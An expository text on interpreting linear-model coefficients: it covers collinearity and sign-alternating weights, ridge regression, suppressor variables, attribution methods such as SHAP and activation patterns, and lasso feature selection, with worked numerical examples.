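Noisy coefficients can still give good predictions, because their errors tend to cancel. Morrissey and Ruxton give an example with 30 observations and two features whose correlation is 0.9. Each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.36. But when one estimate is too high, the other is nearly always too low, so the standard error of the prediction is only 0.16 for a data point one standard deviation above average on both features.

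### Why the weights alternate in sign

The components from the PCA example in the previous section, $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt2$, help explain where large opposite weights come from. They correspond to the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix, the table of correlations among the features. Each eigenvector is a direction in the space of features, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the cases along that direction. For two features, the eigenvalues are $1 + r_{12}$ and $1 - r_{12}$. With a correlation of 0.8, these are 1.8 and 0.2, so the cases differ a lot in the sum of the features and little in their difference.

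Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, use these directions to rewrite the least-squares weights. For two features this gives

$$b_1 = \frac{r_{y1} + r_{y2}}{2(1 + r_{12})} + \frac{r_{y1} - r_{y2}}{2(1 - r_{12})}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{r_{y1} + r_{y2}}{2(1 + r_{12})} - \frac{r_{y1} - r_{y2}}{2(1 - r_{12})}$$

In the example, $b_1$ is 0.28 − 0.50 = −0.22 and $b_2$ is 0.28 + 0.50 = 0.78. The second fraction has the small eigenvalue in its denominator, so it magnifies any difference between the two features' correlations with the outcome. It is added to one weight and subtracted from the other.

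Suppose two features are nearly identical, with $r_{12} = 0.99$, and their correlations with the outcome are 0.61 and 0.59. Their weights are then 1.30 and −0.70. If the two correlations with the outcome were reversed, the weights would be −0.70 and 1.30. In a sample of 50, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.02 between the correlations. The choice of weights hardly affects prediction, since 1.30 and −0.70 explain 38 per cent of the variance in the outcome and a weight of 0.30 on both features explains 36 per cent.

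With many features, least squares adds up one such term for each eigenvector $u_k$, with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$:

$$\hat w = \sum_k \frac{1}{\lambda_k}\,(u_k \cdot r)\,u_k$$

Here $\hat w$ is the list of weights and $r$ is the list of correlations between features and outcome. If neighbouring features are nearly equal, alternately adding and subtracting them gives a total close to zero for every case. Directions with alternating signs therefore have small eigenvalues, and dividing by a small eigenvalue gives them a large influence on $\hat w$. The division magnifies small real differences as well as sampling noise, so alternating weights can persist even in a very large sample.

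### Superconductors and glass

Sharma and colleagues, who are physicists, set two conditions for learning something about a material from a fitted weight. The first, statistical robustness, is that datasets collected under the same physical conditions should give similar weights. The second, physical consistency, is that physically similar features should have weights with the same sign and comparable size, and that no weight should be extremely large.

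They tested ordinary least squares on two main datasets. One covers 21,263 superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. The task is to predict that temperature from 81 features. One feature is the number of elements in the compound, and the other 80 are ten summaries (such as the mean, geometric mean and range) of each of eight properties of its elements, such as atomic mass. The other dataset covers 40,000 particles in computer simulations of a glass-forming liquid. The task is to use 60 features to predict how far each particle will move. These features are six measures of the particle's surroundings, each averaged over ten distances.

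The team first drew 500 bootstrap samples (random samples with replacement), each with ten cases per feature, or 810 materials and 600 particles. Predictions were good overall, but many weights varied between samples by at least their average size, which fails the first condition.

With 200 cases per feature, the weights became much more stable. The models explained about 74 per cent of the variance in both datasets, with almost no difference between training and test data, so overfitting was not the problem. But the average weights hardly changed, and they still switched between positive and negative across similar features. For example, the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass are strongly correlated with each other, and their correlations with critical temperature have the same sign, but their weights had opposite signs.

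The VIFs and eigenvalues were extreme. In the superconductor model, the weighted mean of atomic radius had one of the largest weights and a VIF of around 10,000. In the glass data, the smallest eigenvalue was about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, so some combination of the 60 features was nearly constant across all the particles. Eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues alternated more, as the theory predicts.

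Five further datasets cover wine quality, body temperature from infrared images, household energy use, the popularity of online news, and El Niño. In these, the largest VIF responded to ridge regression much as it did in the physics data, which is good evidence that the noise problem is general. The evidence for alternating weights comes from the two physics datasets, whose features have a natural order that makes the alternation easy to see.

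### What ridge regression repairs

In Sharma and colleagues' scaling, a ridge penalty of strength $\alpha$ on the squared weights replaces $1/\lambda_k$ in the sum above with $1/(\lambda_k + \alpha)$. Directions with eigenvalues far below $\alpha$ then lose most of their influence. The largest possible value of a VIF adapted to ridge is $1/(4\alpha)$, so $\alpha = 0.025$ keeps every feature's VIF at or below 10.

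At $\alpha = 0.1$, with only ten cases per feature, the weights in both physics datasets became much steadier and most of the alternation disappeared, while predictions stayed good. The sign of each weight now tended to match the sign of that feature's separate correlation with the outcome.

That sounds like a cure, but it helps to see what ridge does to the two-feature example, where the formula becomes

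$$b_1 = \frac{(1+\alpha)\,r_{y1} - r_{12}\,r_{y2}}{(1+\alpha)^2 - r_{12}^2}$$

| $\alpha$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Correlation of prediction with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | −0.07 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

The sign of $b_1$ depends on the ridge penalty, but the quality of the predictions barely changes, so a reader can't use accuracy to decide which sign to believe. The correlations are population values with no sampling noise, so −0.22 is the correct coefficient for $x_1$ among cases with equal $x_2$. Ridge pulls it towards a different quantity, which describes how $x_1$ relates to the outcome when $x_2$ is free to vary. Vanhove, in *Collinearity isn't a disease that needs curing*, argues more generally that the common remedies for collinearity bias the estimates, change the research question, or both.

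In an earlier study, *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics*, the same team (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had seen this dependence on $\alpha$ on a larger scale, in ridge models with 276 features of a simulated glass. As they varied $\alpha$ over several orders of magnitude, the relative sizes of the weights changed "chaotically", although accuracy was nearly constant. The weights stabilized only at an $\alpha$ of about 0.1, where accuracy also began to fall.

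In the 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues conclude that there is no fundamental reason to prefer one value of $\alpha$ for interpretation, and that researchers need to select fewer features. But a model with few features can still contain near-duplicates. In the earlier glass study, the lasso models with three, four, five and seven features all included two features with a correlation of 0.99.

### When can the other features stay fixed?

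Morrissey and Ruxton argue that collinearity is not a problem in any general sense. In their view, a feature's coefficient should change when other features are added because it then measures something different, and a change of sign is useful information about how the features relate. Suppose a biologist predicts an animal's reproductive success from its length and mass. The coefficient on mass measures how success varies with mass among animals of equal length, so it reflects something like how well fed they are, and it could well have a different sign from the overall relationship between mass and success.

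They support this with simulations, run 10,000 times for each setting, with correlations between the features from −0.99 to 0.99. The estimates were right on average at every level of correlation, and the standard errors were a fair measure of the uncertainty. They argue that large standard errors correctly reflect how little information the data contain about one feature apart from the others. The simulations assume that the model includes every relevant feature, which is rarely certain with real data.

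This is a good defence of the −0.38 coefficient on weight. Weight and abdomen circumference are similar features whose coefficients have opposite signs, and both coefficients make sense, so physical consistency is too strict as a general rule. *On relationship between regression models and interpretation of multiple regression coefficients* (2012) sets an even stricter rule, that coefficients have meaning only when the features are independent. That rule would exclude nearly every regression on observational data, including many useful ones.

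But a conditional question is useful only if there are cases it applies to. We can use the VIF to estimate how common they are, because after we predict a feature from the others, the standard deviation of what remains is $1/\sqrt{\text{VIF}}$ of the original. For weight in the body-fat data the VIF is 4.1, so about half of the standard deviation remains. If the remainders follow a bell curve, about 4 per cent of people weigh at least one standard deviation of weight more or less than we would predict from their abdomen measurement, so a doctor will meet some of them.

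The weighted mean of atomic radius has a VIF of about 10,000, so only about a hundredth of its standard deviation remains after accounting for the other 80 features. Its coefficient describes a rise of one standard deviation with those features fixed, which is about a hundred times the typical departure from the value they predict. Probably no known superconductor departs by nearly that much. For some features, such as age and age squared, the comparison is impossible by definition because one can't change while the other stays fixed.

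Opposite weights on the mean and geometric mean of atomic mass could be sensible if they were the only two features. The gap between them measures how unequal the masses are, which might matter for superconductivity. Two atoms with masses of 50 each have a mean and a geometric mean of 50, while masses of 10 and 90 give a mean of 50 and a geometric mean of 30. But the model also contains the standard deviation and range of the masses, and it's hard to say what the gap still measures when those are held fixed.

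Salih and Wang (2024) argue in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* that they are not, partly because real features change together, which makes "holding the others constant" unrealistic. They think linear models should be treated the same as complex ones with regard to interpretability. Their objection is convincing for the superconductor model but too strong for weight and abdomen, because people can actually make the comparison.

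Linear regression can explain an individual prediction in the sense of showing how the model computed it, although they also argue that it can't. For someone one standard deviation above average in both weight and abdomen circumference, weight contributes −0.38 to the predicted fat score and abdomen contributes 1.15, for a total of 0.77. Collinearity doesn't change that arithmetic, but it makes the −0.38 misleading as a general fact about weight, since heavier people in these data have more fat.

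## Why can a feature unrelated to the outcome receive a large weight?

In the body-fat data, weight had a negative coefficient, but it was related to body fat. A feature with no relation to the outcome can also get a large coefficient if it helps cancel noise in another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a very simple example. A researcher wants to recover a brain signal $s$ from two measurement channels. The first channel records the signal plus a distractor $d$, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the distractor:

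$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = s$$

Suppose channel $x_1$ records a signal $s$ plus a heartbeat $d$, and channel $x_2$ records only the heartbeat. If the signal is 3 and the heartbeat is 10, the channels read 13 and 10, and subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. The best weights for predicting the signal are therefore 1 and −1, even though $x_2$ contains no information about it. If $s$ and $d$ are unrelated and have variances of 1 and 4, $x_1$ alone explains 20 per cent of the variance in the signal, $x_2$ alone explains none, and the two together explain all of it.

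### Classical, negative and reciprocal suppression

The term "suppressor" comes from Horst (1941). *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression* (Friedman and Wall, 2005) describes Horst's suppressor as a feature that has no correlation with the outcome but correlates with another feature, and that increases the variance explained when added. For example, a written test for mechanics might measure reading speed as well as mechanical skill. If reading speed doesn't matter for the job, subtracting a reading score would improve the prediction. Conger (1974) widened the definition to any feature whose inclusion increases the weight of another feature, so a suppressor can also correlate with the outcome.

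Friedman and Wall brought the various definitions together by fixing each feature's correlation with the outcome and varying the correlation between the features, $r_{12}$. Nazifi and Fadishei (2022), in *Supsim*, describe the resulting regions. Let $x_1$ be the feature more strongly correlated with the outcome, and let neither correlation be negative. The two-feature formula from the previous section then gives these results:

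| Type | $r_{y1}$, $r_{y2}$ | $r_{12}$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal suppression: $r_{12}$ below 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 73% |
| No suppression: $r_{12}$ between 0 and $r_{y2}/r_{y1}$ | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 41% |
| Negative suppression: $r_{12}$ above $r_{y2}/r_{y1}$ | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.78 | −0.22 | 38% |
| Classical suppression: $r_{y2} = 0$ | 0.6, 0 | 0.6 | 0.94 | −0.56 | 56% |

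Without suppression, the features overlap, and each weight is smaller than that feature's correlation with the outcome. In reciprocal suppression, both weights are larger than the correlations because each feature cancels some of the other's noise. Negative suppression is the sign reversal from the previous section. $b_1$ rises above 0.6 as $b_2$ becomes negative, so Conger's definition and the change of sign identify the same cases. Classical suppression is Horst's original type.

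In one of Nazifi and Fadishei's simulated datasets, two features have correlations of 0.07 and 0.065 with the outcome and −0.98 with each other. Each explains less than 1 per cent of the variance alone, but together they explain 49 per cent, and each has a weight of about 3.6. An analyst who first discarded every feature weakly correlated with the outcome would lose both.

### A channel with twice the weight

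Haufe and colleagues' second example has two classes of brain recordings. The first channel averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the second channel has the same average in both. In their sample, the channels' correlations with the class are 0.83 and 0.04. Yet the best possible classifier for these data computes $x_1 + 2x_2$, giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

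Adding $2x_2$ helps because the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. When noise pushes $x_1$ up, $x_2$ tends to be low, so the added term cancels part of the error. The variance within each class falls from 1.02 to 0.42, and the distance between the class averages stays the same.

However, the factor of two is partly due to the units. The second channel varies much less than the first, and when both are standardised, its weight is 0.43 times the size of the first channel's. For standardised features, the two-feature formula gives $b_2 = -r_{12}b_1$ when $r_{y2} = 0$, so a classical suppressor never gets the larger of the two weights.

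With more features, one unrelated to the outcome can receive the largest weight. Suppose ten channels each record the signal, the heartbeat and their own noise, while an eleventh, the suppressor, records only the heartbeat. The best formula averages the ten channels and subtracts the eleventh, which gives the suppressor ten times the weight of any other channel. If the signal, the heartbeat and each channel's own noise have equal variances, the ratio is still nearly six after standardising the channels.

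### Forward and backward models

Haufe and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing two kinds of model. A backward model starts from the measurements and estimates the signal, as regressions and classifiers do. A forward model starts from the signal and describes how it shows up in each measurement:

$$\text{backward: } \hat s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 \qquad\qquad \text{forward: } x_j = a_j s + \text{noise}_j$$

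The numbers $a_j$ form the activation pattern. A surgeon deciding where to cut should look at $a$, because it shows which parts of the brain carry a function. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate should use the weights $w$, which give the best estimate of the signal. The weights have to both pick up the signal and cancel the noise, and you can't tell from a single weight which it is doing.

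For any linear backward model, there is exactly one corresponding forward model whose noise is uncorrelated with the estimated signal. With a single output, its pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\text{variance of } \hat s}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the table of variances and covariances of the features. Each entry of $\Sigma_x w$ is the covariance between one feature and the model's output. In the heartbeat example the variances of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 5 and 4 and their covariance is 4, so

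$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The suppressor gets zero. In the two-class example, the same calculation gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the channel with twice the weight again gets zero.

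Patterns and weights also differ in real recordings. Haufe and colleagues extracted five components of the brain's alpha rhythm from 59 electrodes on the scalp of a resting person. A single electrical source inside the head reproduced each component's pattern with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98, but its weights with a correlation of only 0.27 to 0.56. Electrical activity spreads smoothly through the head, so this is good evidence that the patterns are closer to the physiology than the weights are.

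But the pattern loses a lot of information. Haufe and colleagues show that for a least-squares model with one outcome, it is proportional to the covariance of each feature with that outcome, which an analyst could calculate without fitting a model. In the body-fat data, the value for body weight would become positive again, and the reader would lose the comparison between people with equal abdomen circumferences. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* (Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues, 2017) adds that brain studies often have too few samples to estimate the covariances well, which limits the method's practical use.

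### Why sparsity does not remove suppressors

A sparse model uses only a few features, and a suppressor can be one of the most useful. In the eleven-channel example with equal variances, one signal channel explains 33 per cent of the variance in the signal. Adding a second signal channel raises this to 40 per cent, while adding the heartbeat channel, which is the suppressor, raises it to 50 per cent. So the best two-feature model includes the heartbeat channel. The best three-feature model also includes it and explains 67 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for three signal channels.

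The lasso can leave out a suppressor if the penalty is heavy. In the original two-channel example, with standardised features and a penalty that shrinks a lone coefficient by $\lambda$, the lasso keeps only $x_1$ when $\lambda$ is between about 0.21 and 0.45. That model explains at most 20 per cent of the variance, although a model with both features can explain all of it. An analyst who chooses the penalty by the model's error on new cases, as Tibshirani did for the prostate data, would choose a lighter one and keep the suppressor.

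Haufe and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 64 channels arranged in a square. The signal was present in the upper left and lower left corners, and a strong distractor was present in the upper left and upper right. They fitted logistic regressions to 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each and compared the weights with the true signal pattern. The average correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. For activation patterns calculated from the same models, it was at least 0.96. All three sets of weights were large in the upper right corner, where there was no signal, and these weights were stable from one dataset to the next, so checking only for stable coefficients would not have ruled them out.

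The lasso penalty helped somewhat, but less than ridge. Haufe and colleagues conclude that making the weights sparse does not make them interpretable as a map of the signal. A model with few nonzero weights may extract a signal present in many channels. In the heartbeat example, both weights are nonzero but only one channel contains the signal. Researchers who believe that few brain regions are involved can put the lasso penalty on the activation pattern instead. Haufe and colleagues do not object to penalising the weights to improve accuracy, since a better estimate of the signal also gives a better pattern.

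### Which explanation methods credit the suppressor?

Many methods in the field of explainable AI assign each feature an importance score. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, propose a minimum requirement for these scores. A feature $X_j$ should count as important only if it has a statistical relation to the outcome $Y$:

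$$X_j \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \text{ and } Y \text{ are not independent}$$

A model can depend heavily on a feature that is unrelated to the outcome in the data. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women and raises some marker in the blood, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A good model will use sex to correct the marker level, and a clinician who sees that the model uses sex may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease.

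Suppose the marker's normal level is 10 in women and 14 in men, and the disease adds 3. A good score is then the marker level, minus 4 if the patient is male. The score has only two terms, and both features are easy to understand, but the −4 makes it look as if being male protects against the disease.

Wilming and colleagues tested explanation methods on linear classifiers, using simulated images similar to Haufe's 64-channel data. They scored each method on how well it ranked pixels related to the class above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the signal was strong, activation patterns scored close to 1, but some popular methods still scored around 0.6.

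A second paper derives the results by algebra for a case with two features. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) let the first feature carry the class and the second carry only noise, with a correlation of $c$ between the two features' noise. The best weights are in the ratio 1 to $-c\,s_1/s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise. Whenever $c$ is not zero, the second feature gets a weight. They then worked out what each method would report:

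| Method | What it measures | Does the suppressor get credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | change in the output per unit of the feature | yes |
| Permutation importance | loss of accuracy after shuffling the feature's values | yes |
| LIME | weights of a simple linear model fitted around one case | yes |
| Counterfactual explanation | smallest change to the inputs that alters the decision | yes |
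| SHAP | the feature's average addition to a prediction | yes |
| Activation pattern | covariance of the feature with the output | no |
| Marginal plot | average output among cases with the same value of the feature | no |
| FIRM | how much that average output varies | no |

The three methods that assign no importance to the unrelated feature all measure how the output varies with one feature while the others vary as they usually do. That is very close to the definition of importance that Wilming and colleagues chose, so it isn't surprising that these methods meet it. The results show which methods can be used to check whether a feature is related to the outcome, but they can't show that importance should be defined by that relation.

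### Suppressors in non-linear models

The activation pattern gives one answer for a whole linear model, but in a non-linear model a feature's influence can differ from case to case. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea with a method called PatternLocal. They illustrate it with two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a distractor $d$:

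$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The outcome is positive if the signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign and negative otherwise. The best score is $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1s_2$. Near any case, a linear approximation to this score has weights proportional to $s_2$, $s_1$ and $s_1 - s_2$. If $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = -1$, the weights are proportional to −1, 2 and 3, so the suppressor $x_3$ gets the largest weight.

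PatternLocal takes such a linear approximation and calculates how each feature varies with the approximation's output among nearby training cases. The covariances of $x_3$ with the three features are in the ratio 1 to −1 to 1. Multiplying these by the features' weights and adding the results gives −1 − 2 + 3 = 0, so PatternLocal assigns the suppressor zero importance.

But this calculation uses the covariances of the whole population. Among cases that are very close together, most of the correlation between features disappears, and the pattern becomes nearly proportional to the original weights. So the neighbourhood must be fairly wide for the method to work.

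Gjølbye and colleagues tested the method on neural networks that classified images containing simple shapes. It beat the other explanation methods when the task depended on a combination of shapes, or when the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes and correlated noise, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better, even though they ignore the model. The team tuned every method against the correct answers, which a user with real data wouldn't have. The method also needs representative training data near each case, and the images must be roughly aligned.

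### How often do suppressors get high weights?

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, argue that Haufe and colleagues' examples are special cases with weak signals. They used five minutes of resting brain activity, recorded on 38 usable channels from electrodes implanted in one epilepsy patient. They divided the recording into trials of two imaginary conditions and added an artificial signal to some channels in one condition, so the noise was real but they knew exactly which channels contained the signal. They varied the signal's strength and the number of channels that had it, then trained two linear classifiers, one of them sparse.

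Both classifiers sometimes ranked a channel without the signal above channels that had it, but only when the signal was weak. In most settings, such a channel was unlikely to rank in the top ten. The sparse classifier made fewer of these errors. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights are sometimes a reliable guide to where the signal is.

The two-feature formula helps explain why signal strength matters. A classical suppressor's standardised weight is $|r_{12}|$ times as large as the informative feature's, and $|r_{12}|$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{1 - r_{y1}^2}$. If the informative feature has a correlation of 0.45 with the outcome, the suppressor's weight can be up to 89 per cent as large. If the correlation is 0.95, the limit is 31 per cent, because the informative feature contains little noise to cancel.

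So the two studies don't really conflict. But the 2018 study used one patient and placed the artificial signal without regard to how the noise was correlated, so it can't show how common high-weight suppressors are in other data. The study acknowledges that it isn't easy to tell whether a real dataset has a strong enough signal. Wilming and colleagues likewise say that the size of the problem is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between fields.

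### True to the model or true to the data?

Is the weight on a suppressor a mistake? In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) address a closely related question about Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected prediction when someone learns that feature, taken over every order in which they could learn the features of a case. To calculate it, we have to assume something about the features that are still unknown.

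Interventional Shapley values draw the unknown features from the whole population, ignoring any correlation with the known features. For a linear model, each feature then gets its coefficient times its difference from the average. Observational Shapley values draw the unknown features from cases that match the known ones, so correlated features share credit, and even a feature the model doesn't use can get some. In Chen and colleagues' model of mortality, body mass index got credit this way because it was correlated with waist circumference and other features that the model did use.

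They argue that neither version is better in general. In a test on loan data, they changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to average values and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much more with the interventional ranking, so that ranking is more useful to an applicant who wants a different decision. In a second test, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a lasso. They found more of the 40 genes with the observational ranking. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also recommends the interventional version for explaining a model and the observational one for exploring data.

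On this view, the weight of −1 on the heartbeat channel is true to the model, because the formula subtracts that channel. But the observational version also gives this suppressor a nonzero value. Suppose $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, so the channels show 3 and 2 and the prediction is 1. The interventional values are 3 and −2. For the observational values, assume both sources follow bell curves. Someone who knows only $x_2$ expects a prediction of 0, and someone who knows only $x_1$ expects 0.6. Learning $x_2$ therefore adds 0 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second. Its value is the average, 0.2, and $x_1$ gets the other 0.8.

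A suppressor can receive a large weight because it is related to the outcome once the other feature is known. In the medical example, a man and a woman with a marker of 14 have different risks, since 14 is normal for him and high for her. The weight of −4 on being male therefore correctly describes both the formula and patients with equal markers. It is wrong only if someone takes it to mean that men get the disease less often overall.

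Wilming and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on a model can be useful to know, for example when looking for errors in the model. But they argue that it isn't enough, because correlated features can't vary independently in the real data. They also warn that a doctor who sees a high score for a feature known to be unrelated to the disease may lose trust in a good model. That is a danger, but giving the feature a score of zero hides its influence on the model. If a clerk records a male patient as female, his score rises by 4, and a doctor couldn't tell this from an activation pattern that gives sex a zero.

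## When features overlap, which one does the lasso keep?

A suppressor gets a weight although it has no relation to the outcome. Conversely, the lasso can give zero weight to a feature closely related to the outcome, because another feature carries nearly the same information. Which of the two it keeps can depend on a tiny difference in the data, or on nothing in the data.

### Two identical features

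Suppose a hospital wants to predict how long patients will stay. In its records, every patient with a diabetes diagnosis also has an insulin prescription, and nobody else has one, so the two columns are identical. Each has a correlation of 0.6 with length of stay. The model's prediction depends only on the sum of the two weights, because $b_1x + b_2x = (b_1 + b_2)x$. If the lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights must add up to 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Here are four ways to do that:

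| Weight on diabetes | Weight on insulin | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1.5 | −1 | 2.5 | 3.25 |

All four give the same prediction for every patient. The lasso rules out the last one, since weights of opposite sign add to the penalty and gain nothing. But the first three have the same penalty, and so does every other split in which neither weight is negative. The data can't choose among them. (Ridge regression penalises the squares, so it prefers the even split.)

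Software still has to print one answer. A common algorithm starts with all weights at zero and updates them one at a time. If the diabetes column comes first, the algorithm sets the weight on diabetes to 0.5 and leaves insulin at zero, because insulin's remaining covariance with the errors, 0.1, is no larger than the penalty. If the insulin column comes first, insulin gets the 0.5. The order of the columns therefore determines whether the formula seems to be about a disease or a drug.

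Ryan Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, shows how far this can go. For a given penalty, the lasso has either one solution or infinitely many. All the solutions make the same predictions on the data and have the same sum of absolute weights. No two of them give a feature opposite signs, which is a real advantage over least squares when there are more features than cases. But they can contain different features. In an example with five cases and ten features, two algorithms returned these weights for the first four features, and zero for the rest:

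$$(-0.893,\ 0.620,\ 0.375,\ 0.497) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (-0.893,\ 0.869,\ 0.624,\ 0)$$

Since the predictions are equal, the fourth feature must be the average of the second and third, up to rounding. The second solution replaces 0.497 of the fourth feature with about 0.249 each of the second and third, so whether the fourth feature looks important depends on the algorithm.

Exact ties are rare with continuous measurements. Ryan Tibshirani shows that if the features come from a continuous distribution, the lasso has a single solution with probability 1, however many features there are. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) includes the main step of the proof as an exercise. *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator* (2017) gives the exact condition under which a set of features has no ties for any outcome. Ties require discrete features,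 such as yes-or-no columns, or columns that somebody has processed. For those cases, Tibshirani gives a way to compute the smallest and largest weight each feature can have, so the analyst can see which features appear in every solution.

### Two nearly identical features

A unique lasso solution can still be close to arbitrary. Suppose two standardised features have correlations of 0.50 and 0.49 with the outcome and 0.95 with each other, and $\lambda = 0.35$. At the lasso solution, every feature in the model has an absolute covariance of exactly $\lambda$ with the prediction errors, and every feature left out has an absolute covariance of at most $\lambda$. We can use this rule to check a candidate solution by hand.

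With $x_1$ alone in the model, its weight is 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15. The covariance of $x_2$ with the errors is then

$$0.49 - 0.95 \times 0.15 = 0.3475$$

which is just under 0.35, so $x_2$ stays out and the weights are (0.15, 0). If we swap the two correlations with the outcome, the same calculation gives (0, 0.15). A difference of 0.01 between the correlations decides which feature gets everything.

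The lasso keeps both features only if their correlations with the outcome are even closer than that. With $r_{y1}$ fixed at 0.50, it keeps only $x_1$ when $r_{y2}$ is below about 0.493 and only $x_2$ when $r_{y2}$ is above about 0.508. If the variables are normally distributed, the difference between the two correlations has a standard error of about 0.027 in samples of 100 cases, nearly twice the width of the range in which the lasso keeps both. It would therefore keep only $x_1$ in a little over half of such samples, only $x_2$ in about a quarter, and both in most of the rest.

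Choosing between $x_1$ and $x_2$ makes little difference to accuracy. A model with $x_1$ explains up to 25 per cent of the variance in the outcome, a model with $x_2$ up to 24 per cent, and a model with both only slightly more than 25 per cent. The choice matters more to individuals. The predictions of the two one-feature models correlate at 0.95, and if a lender used each model to approve the top half of applicants, about one applicant in ten would be approved under one model and rejected under the other.

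### When does the lasso find the true features?

With enough cases and a penalty below 0.30, the lasso would keep both features in this example, because both have nonzero least-squares coefficients in the population (0.35 and 0.15). With three or more features, even unlimited data may not be enough for the lasso to identify which features have nonzero coefficients.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, assume that the outcome really is a linear function of a few relevant features plus noise, and that all the other features have true coefficients of zero. They ask when the lasso will find exactly the relevant features, with the right signs, as the number of cases grows. The answer is a rule they call the irrepresentable condition. To check it for an irrelevant feature, regress that feature on the relevant ones and call the resulting coefficients $c_j$. Let $s_j$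 be 1 if relevant feature $j$ has a positive true coefficient and −1 if it has a negative one. Then the condition is

$$\Big|\sum_j c_j s_j\Big| < 1$$

for every irrelevant feature. If it fails, there is no penalty that makes the lasso reliably select the right set. (There is a small gap between the version that is necessary and the version that is sufficient, which rarely matters.)

Their example has two uncorrelated relevant features and one irrelevant feature built from them, where $e$ is independent noise:

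$$x_3 = \tfrac23 x_1 + \tfrac23 x_2 + \tfrac13 e$$

If the true coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2 and 3, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, which exceeds 1, so the condition fails. If they are −2 and 3, with the same correlations among the features, the sum is −2/3 + 2/3 = 0, and the condition holds.

Suppose that only $x_1$ and $x_2$ are in the model and both have positive weights. By the covariance rule, each has a covariance of $\lambda$ with the errors, so $x_3$ has a covariance of $\tfrac23\lambda + \tfrac23\lambda = \tfrac43\lambda$. This exceeds the limit of $\lambda$, so $x_3$ has to enter. Changing the penalty doesn't help, because the covariance and the limit both scale with $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and unlimited data, the solution is (1.7, 2.7, 0.3). The penalty shrinks the weights of the two relevant features, and $x_3$ partly compensates at a smaller penalty, because one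 unit of weight on it replaces two thirds of a unit on each of the others. When the true coefficients have opposite signs, $x_3$ can't compensate for both at once, and the solution is (−1.9, 2.9, 0).

In Zhao and Yu's simulation with 1,000 cases and coefficients of 2 and 3, $x_3$ was the first feature to enter the model as they relaxed the penalty, and it stayed in. An analyst who stopped early would have a one-term formula containing the only feature with no effect of its own.

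How often does the condition hold? It always does with only two features, unless they are perfectly correlated. It also holds if every correlation is small enough, but the limit is strict. With five relevant features, correlations below 1/9 guarantee it, and somewhat larger ones can break it. Zhao and Yu also drew correlation matrices at random, 1,000 for each setting, and counted how many satisfied the condition:

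| Features | One eighth of them relevant | Half of them relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 33.8% |
| 32 | 83.1% | 1.3% |
| 256 | 19.5% | 0% |

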